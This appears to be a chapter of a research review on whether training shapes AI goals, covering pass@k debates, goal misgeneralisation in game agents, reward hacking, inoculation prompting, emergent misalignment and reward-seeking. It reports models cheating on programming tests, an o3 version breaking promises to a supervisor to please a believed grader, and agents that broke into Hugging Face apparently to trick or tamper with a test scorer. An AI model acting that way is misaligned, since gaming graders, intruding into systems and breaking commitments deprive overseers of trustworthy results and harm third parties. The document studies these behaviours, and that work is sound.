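Pretraining on human text probably does the most to make good answers reachable. If a model picked 20 words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would have about a 1 in 10⁹⁴ chance of producing a particular 20-word answer. Pretraining concentrates the probability on text that people might write, including solutions to many kinds of problem. A wolf's genes give it a working body, but they preserve only what its own ancestors passed on, whereas a model can learn from the writing of many unrelated people.

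Developers can also write demonstrations. Qu gave one of the models that had learned nothing, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 worked examples of chained operations. The examples raised its success rate from 0% to 6.4%, and reinforcement learning then increased it to 45%. Perhaps the closest parallel in evolution is a bacterium that picks up a useful gene from another species.

Partial rewards give credit for progress towards a behaviour, much as a weak squirt may have benefited an archerfish's ancestors. Clay and colleagues trained a model on a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Rewarding only the right answer raised the success rate from 3.9% to 10.2%. Rewarding intermediate steps as well raised it to 92.2%. The starting rate of 3.9% is too high to support Clay and colleagues' conclusion that partial rewards can teach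 behaviours the base model almost never produces. After they had trained the model to avoid the right answer, its success rate stayed at 0% even with partial rewards, although it began to earn more credit for intermediate steps.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides better evidence, from programming tasks that the base model never solved in any of its sampled attempts. Training first rewarded programs according to the share of tests they passed, and then rewarded only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

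Partial rewards can make a missing trait reachable, but they can also favour a substitute because they reward near misses. In the quotation experiment, Clay and colleagues gave some models credit for text that resembled the target. This helped Qwen3-1.7B, which reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. But a model that already knew the quotation ended up producing exact copies less often than when only a perfect copy counted.

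Another option is to mix in easier tasks. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that a model learned a hard task it had never solved at first once the training set included easier versions, even though it received no partial credit. In nature, changing conditions sometimes present easier problems before harder ones, but nobody arranges them in that order.

Finally, practice at one thing can improve another, because the same weights produce both. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a calculation in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. If a problem takes five independent steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises each step to 70%, it solves the problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). They trained models only on single steps in invented algebraic systems and tested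 them on chains of two to five steps. Success on the chains correlated strongly with the product of the success rates on the steps (correlations between 0.69 and 0.96).

Qu's models performed every step almost perfectly but still couldn't complete a chain, so multiplying the success rates for single steps can be a poor guide to success on the whole chain. They had to choose each next step themselves and keep going, which single-step exercises don't test. In evolution, selection for one trait can similarly bring along another when the same genes affect both, but the second trait is as likely to be useless, like a curly tail, as useful.

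### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models abilities that they lacked, or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

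A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will almost always fail on a single try, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should outperform the base model however many attempts the base model gets.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how well base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning solved mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved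 at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 256 attempts at each it almost certainly solves both, so its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training raises one chance to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

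Base models may reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Results were similar for programming problems, where it is hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing. Their claim that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model rests partly on a much smaller check of 16 answers from each model to two problems.

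*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reaches a different conclusion. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), it shows that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. This doesn't directly contradict Yue and colleagues, who left open whether much more training would change their result.

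The 2026 experiments suggest that the outcome depends on where the model starts and how much help it gets. Cai and colleagues tested five models on three sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. But one model rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on a competition set, while another fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on an easier one.

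Cai and colleagues then tried a graded method. They sampled 256 answers to each problem to find those that the model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all, and trained it on worked solutions to about 20 of them. They then used reinforcement learning on problems suited to the model's current level, and ran the whole cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226. The trained models still failed in 350 cases, including 38 that the base models had solved. Some of the changes in each direction are probably luck. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so these results aren't evidence that reinforcement learning could do this alone.

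Qu's models had help too, from worked examples, but reinforcement learning then raised their many-attempt scores further. Qwen3-1.7B's pass@64 rose from 18% after the examples to 48% after reinforcement learning. Models that already solved most problems within 64 attempts improved mainly at pass@1.

Yue and colleagues therefore seem to be right about ordinary reinforcement learning with all-or-nothing rewards, at least on average and for the models they tested. They acknowledge that their results don't set a limit on reinforcement learning in general, and they call for better exploration and longer training. All these experiments also use models that are small by current standards.

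Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes that training elicits an ability if it only makes the model more reliable at something the base model could already do in practice. But what a model can do in practice depends on how many attempts it gets. Wang and colleagues treat a model with a 0.24% success rate as unable to solve the problem, so they count the rise to 17% as a new ability. Yet a model with a 0.24% chance per attempt would solve the problem about 92% of the time in 1,024 attempts, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues it already had the ability before the training.

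### From "training would favour it" to "the model will have it"

Someone who argues that a model will scheme, or be honest, because training would reward it needs to show that the behaviour, or some first stage of it, will occur often enough during training and in the situations that developers actually train on. The behaviour must also earn more reward than what the model is already doing by then, since the push towards it depends on r(a) − J. If a model already earns full reward by doing its tasks properly, there is no push towards scheming that also earns full reward. If the behaviour develops in several stages, each stage must earn more reward than what the model was doing before it.

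The opposite argument, that a model won't end up with a behaviour it has never shown, needs just as much care. If a behaviour doesn't occur in n independent samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If testers see no scheming in 10,000 conversations, for example, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, and a million training attempts would then contain about 300 cases. Gemma's six solved problems are a real example of behaviour that was missed in a test but later appeared in training.

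This kind of argument also gets weaker as models explore more. Action B had a 0.1% chance of turning up in a million samples, but it would have about a 63% chance in a billion.

Reasoning may matter more than the number of samples. A model that thinks before it acts can work out an unusual action instead of stumbling on it, just as gunsmiths could design guns without waiting for a mutation. Suppose, for illustration, that a model considers how the grading program works in one of every 1,000 attempts, and that in one of every 100 of those it thinks of a way to cheat and tries it. It would then cheat in one of every 100,000 attempts, or about ten times in a million. If the model had to find the same action by chance, there might be no realistic prospect of it occurring.

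Turner's doubts about reward-seekers depend partly on agents not exploring in this way. He says in *Reward is not the optimization target* that he hasn't tried to analyse what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. If he is right that capable agents would avoid becoming reward-seekers, an agent's reasoning can prevent a behaviour from appearing in training as well as introduce it. But the behaviour would be missing because of the model's existing goals, and could appear if those goals changed.

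## Do trained models end up pursuing what they were trained on?

A model can do everything its training rewards and still be pursuing something else. To check for this, researchers train a model in a setting where two goals call for the same actions, then move it to one where the goals call for different actions. The early experiments used video games, and more recent ones use language models.

### A coin at the end of every level

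In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded their agents only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

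Running to the right was a substitute trait. The game never rewarded running itself, only collecting coins, so the reward was correct throughout. But running to the right had always led to the coin in training, and it seems to have been easier to learn than seeking the coin, perhaps because an agent can do it without recognising a coin.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin. If an agent that only runs right hit half of the moved coins by accident, it would collect 99 coins on average in 100 levels, two of them with moved coins, while an agent that looks for coins could collect all 100. Training could evidently make use of such a small difference, although a new mutation with a 1% advantage usually disappears from a population of animals.

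Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. An agent controlling a mouse was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. It still did so if the cheese's position had varied a little during training, and stopped only when the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so this choice is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines.

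The agent's behaviour most resembled human appetites in a game with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up a key. The researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

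### What was the agent pursuing?

"Run right" is a guess about the CoinRun agents' goal, since they could also have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests, which favoured running right. They also found that the part of the agent that chooses moves had learned a direction, while the part that predicts future reward had learned a location, so an agent like this may not have a single goal.

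Success rates can be misleading too. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the game, an agent trained with the coin always on the right got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. This doesn't show that the agent was pursuing coins, because a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of them, and the difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. In one level the trained agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent trained with a method designed to fix the problem got the coin in 65.42% of the test levels, and went back for it in the same situation.

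Behaviour during training is even less informative. Suppose we think an agent is equally likely to be a coin-seeker or a right-runner, and we watch it collect the coin in 1,000 ordinary levels. Our estimate should stay at 50%, because both would have done that. Testing the agent on a level where the coin has been moved is more informative. If a coin-seeker would miss the coin 5% of the time and a right-runner 45% of the time, one miss raises the probability that the agent is a right-runner from 50% to 90%. One success lowers it from 50% to only about 37%, because right-runners often hit the coin by accident. This calculation also assumes that coin-seeker and right-runner are the right alternatives to consider.

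Examining an agent's internal state can help explain why it misses the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking helped, but when the request depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that its internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent didn't choose to ignore the coin, just as a squirrel doesn't choose not to plan for winter. Langosco and colleagues' agents may have been slightly different, since they missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

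### More failures under correct feedback

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, collected five examples from different kinds of system. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new bot and kept losing points, although it could see its own rewards. When they instead flipped the agent's observations upside down, it got stuck.

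Shah and colleagues count only the first of these failures as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still navigated well and was following a recognisable goal. That failure also did more damage, because the agent used its skill to collect penalties, whereas an agent that stood still would usually have scored about zero. Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent its goal internally.

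In another example, an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, the agents usually destroyed all the monsters, but this one kept collecting shields even after that, when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

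An agent can also create the new situation by its own success. In a game about chopping trees, trees grow back faster when more of them are left. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting better always earned it more reward. Once it was good, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost no reward for a long time. Because it was still training, it eventually learned to leave enough trees standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, it cut down every tree.

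The same thing can happen without any change to a model's weights. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. Gopher correctly handled sums with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering, even though the instructions said to give the answer when all the values were known.

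Shah and colleagues built three of their five examples to demonstrate the problem, so the collection doesn't show how common it is. In several of these cases, more varied training produced the behaviour the designers wanted. But the designers have to know what to vary, which is easy when it is the position of a coin in a game.

### Good answers, more cheating

Training can also go wrong through a language model's reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, asked whether a model could learn to cheat from examples in which it never cheats. They used programming problems that each came with tests, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the model had to write a program that finds the smallest of three numbers, but the wrong test gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass that test only by making a special exception for it, which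 the researchers counted as cheating.

They first told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if it had to write such exceptions, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They then threw away the cheating answers, using another model to identify them and checking many by hand. This left 146 honest solutions with the reasoning that led to them. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the instruction that encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same type, it cheated significantly more often than before. A copy trained on the same solutions with the instruction left in place cheated less often.

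The model's reasoning probably explains this. In half of the honest solutions, the model mentioned the tests while working towards the answer. It stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered writing an exception but then wrote the correct program. Training made such reasoning more common, and on new problems the model sometimes went on to cheat.

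However, the labels were perfect only for the final programs. The training loss also covered the reasoning, so the model was learning to reproduce text about passing tests. This makes the result weaker evidence than CoinRun that a model can learn a goal different from the selection criterion. It does show that a developer who checks only the final answers can misjudge what a model will learn from the training examples.

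The effect also depended on the model. Training on the same data raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with. In every model, though, leaving out the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it in. Azarbal and colleagues tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. They also hadn't trained a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would be the obvious way to test whether the reasoning is responsible.

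Turner, who supervised the project, sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A commenter on the study objects that the experiment supports a different claim, that training makes a written line of reasoning more likely when it leads to a right answer, because the reasoning is part of the output. Turner's theory requires training to strengthen the hidden computation behind that reasoning, but training might instead change the computation towards whatever produces the same words most easily.

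### The same answers with different instructions

In October 2025, two groups published a technique called inoculation prompting, which is meant to let a model learn something useful from flawed examples without learning the flaw. Developers keep the answers in the examples but rewrite each instruction to ask openly for the flaw. When they later use the model without that instruction, it shows the flaw less often.

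Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this in four settings with small language models.

| Training answers | Unwanted habit | Instruction during training | Result without that instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass only the visible test | Writing in the expected result | Write code that works only on this test | Less cheating and more correct programs |
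| Scores for restaurant reviews | Scoring a review highly because it mentions ambience | Score such reviews higher | Recovers most of the lost accuracy |
| Maths answers that agree with the user, who is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers too | The user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, but slightly worse maths |
| Persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit | Abuse | Write a mean reply | Less abuse |

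In the programming experiment, every training example was a cheat, yet with two of the four instructions the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model could still learn from these examples the language's syntax and how to follow instructions. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt after training.

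The technique can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions tend to work better if they bring out the bad habit more strongly before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In the fifth, the programming task in the table, the instructions worked even though none of them had made the untrained model cheat.

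In a simpler demonstration, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the finished model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the finished model answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

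Tan and colleagues think that an instruction of this kind makes the habit less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. If we treat the choice of language as a single action to which the softmax formula gives probability p, the usual loss pushes its score up by

1 − p

Suppose the model would normally choose Spanish 1% of the time. The push towards Spanish is then 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 90%, the push falls to 0.1, which removes most of the pressure to become a model that speaks Spanish. The push towards capitals stays high because the instruction doesn't mention them.

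One of their experiments supports this explanation. They taught a model that a character called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations could inoculate the model after it had learned them, but not before.

In these experiments, training rewards the same answers with and without the instruction. The instruction changes only the context in which the model gives those answers, but this is enough to change its later behaviour. So the selection criterion doesn't determine the trait by itself, even when we know exactly which answers the model learned from. Animal breeders can't do anything similar, because they can't instruct a hen to peck her neighbours only temporarily.

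### Bad habits that spread

Some substitute traits are much broader than anything in the training data. In emergent misalignment, a model trained only to write insecure programs may start promoting hostility to humans. Tan and colleagues reproduced this by training models on insecure programs, examples of cheating on tasks, and harmless answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Similar answers that expressed popular tastes didn't have this effect.

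They then added one instruction to all three sets of training data: "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models' answers to other questions became much less misaligned. But the models still learned the narrow habits, including writing insecure code, and still showed them after the researchers removed the instruction.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a model treats the training examples as evidence about what kind of assistant would write them. Someone who keeps slipping security holes into other people's programs is probably malicious, so training on those programs makes the model more malicious in general. If the model has already been told in the instruction that the assistant is malicious, the examples give it no reason to become more malicious in general. This explanation is less convincing for the recorder solos, unless the model associates strange tastes with bad intentions.

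Inoculation hasn't always removed the broad misalignment completely. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculated model could still give misaligned answers when told "You write insecure code", although they had never used that instruction in training and it doesn't ask for anything malicious. They can't explain why. Testing the model only with its usual instructions would have missed these answers.

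### The argument about reward

Language models that cheat have revived an older debate about whether reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward. Turner expected agents to form goals from things that accompanied reward, such as tidying up, and to care about reward itself only weakly, if at all. In 2023 he added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* that limits his argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which make successful actions more likely without building a separate model of the environment for planning.

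Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thinks Turner's essay has misled its readers. He argues that people and language models do optimise reward, and that this is why Claude, Anthropic's model, sometimes cheats to get it. He also thinks even Turner's limited claim is wrong, because a model-free method can train a system that pursues reward in its own way.

In his example, there are two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network that takes no input learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter stops training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one, because it learned an action rather than the goal of getting the reward.

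Now suppose the network's input includes its past lever pulls and the reward from each, and that the rewarded lever sometimes switches during training. The same training method can teach the network to detect a switch. When the left lever stops giving reward, the network tries it perhaps five more times and then changes to the right one, so it follows the reward without any further change to its weights.

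Branwen's example shows that model-free training can produce a system that pursues reward. It doesn't show whether language models are such systems, because a network of the first kind also earns full reward as long as the levers stay the same. The second network also needs to have seen payments move, just as agents in CoinRun needed to have seen coins move.

There are reasons to expect today's training to be more like the second case. Turner himself acknowledges that if an agent is trained on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them might strengthen its thoughts about reward, while each task's particular skills are strengthened only by that task. A commenter on *Physics of RL* makes the same point and adds that a model that thinks about reward may find effective ways to get it sooner.

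*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) argues that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. A motive to get reward does this directly, because it leads the model to take whatever actions it believes will earn high reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal and needs no extra steps of reasoning. Several closely related motives are plausible for the same two reasons.

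Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He says he hadn't properly considered that language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training alone won't turn a model into a reward-seeker.

Turner also separates two things that are both called "reward hacking". A model that writes the expected results into a program has found an unintended way to do well on the task. A model that pursues reward for its own sake would try to change the reward itself, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. He thinks almost all the reward hacking seen so far is of the first kind, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had the chance to modify its own reward function and almost never did.

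MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes modern agents that often cheat, sometimes against instructions, and that reason explicitly about fooling the grader. It cites Thaman's finding that the model wrote out a justification in 72% of cheating episodes. Thaman takes this as a sign that models often present an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Such a model might sincerely be trying to do the task as it understands it, so these episodes don't settle the argument between Turner and Branwen.

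### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test is to change what the model thinks will earn reward and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by training copies of a model on invented documents about graders. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, and in another it rewards honesty. They then put each copy in a situation where it could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

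The experiment used a version of OpenAI's o3 saved late in the reinforcement learning that builds its abilities. The copy that believed a grader rewarded finished tasks broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed a grader rewarded honesty. The model's written reasoning before it acted often made its motive explicit.

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce something like a reward-seeker. A model that valued honesty would have kept the promise in both cases, and one that valued finishing the task would have broken it in both. Anyone who tested only the second copy would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time and might have concluded it was honest.

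A loyal assistant might also care what graders want if it thought they spoke for its developers, so Højmark and colleagues set the grader's preferences against what users or developers want. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. Even before they trained it to cheat, its behaviour shifted by 33% on average towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred. Training it to cheat raised the shift to 86%.

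The o3 result wouldn't satisfy Turner's conditions for a reward-seeker. Under those conditions, a system must choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied settings, after ordinary training, and must try to influence the reward signal itself. The 87% figure comes from one situation, and breaking a promise doesn't tamper with a reward signal. But a developer who wants a model to keep its promises still has a problem, even if the model wouldn't rewrite its reward function.

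In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one critic objects to treating thoughts about graders as a sign of any special motive. The critic argues that any capable language model will try to work out what process produced the text in front of it, and that this process is often a grading program. A researcher who studies this behaviour replied by pointing to the experiment with invented documents. That seems a good reply, because correctly guessing that there is a grader doesn't explain why a model breaks promises for one grader and keeps them for another.

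A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable measure of how often it seeks reward. In a July 2026 post on reward-seeking, OpenAI warns that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. The post counts a model as a reward-seeker whether it wants a grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other goal from further training.

In another post, OpenAI describes models near the end of ability-building training that reasoned about tests and graders so elaborately that researchers couldn't tell whether a model believed it was in training. Models can also guess wrongly about what earns reward. For example, a model might recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions and still conclude that obedience will earn reward.

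The version of o3 in these experiments isn't the one people used, which had further training. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a commenter quotes some figures for models in use. Reviewers confirmed reasoning about graders or tests in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its programming agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. The commenter thinks these figures are, if anything, too low. He sees them as proof that later training hasn't completely removed the habit, and says the biggest open question is how much of it training has removed and how much it has only hidden.

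The behaviour may not be limited to OpenAI's models. In October 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, reported that GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions during training will affect its later behaviour. Such reasoning could lead to scheming, although a model can consider the effect without acting on it.

### OpenAI's agents and the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

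The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they had joined the attack. According to Greenblatt, the most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks.

This is closer to what Branwen describes than to an agent that just wants to do its assigned work. Some agents meant to interfere with the scoring itself, which is also closer to Turner's stricter idea of reward-seeking than writing the expected results into a program is. But the score in this test isn't necessarily the reward that shaped the agents in training. They may have learned a more general habit of finding out how a task is marked and doing whatever passes.

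The investigation covered about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week, and counted only the reasons the agents wrote down. An agent that valued a high score for its own sake could have written the same thing as one that wanted a high score to avoid being retrained. Telling them apart would require giving the agents a choice between a high score that led to retraining and a low score that didn't.
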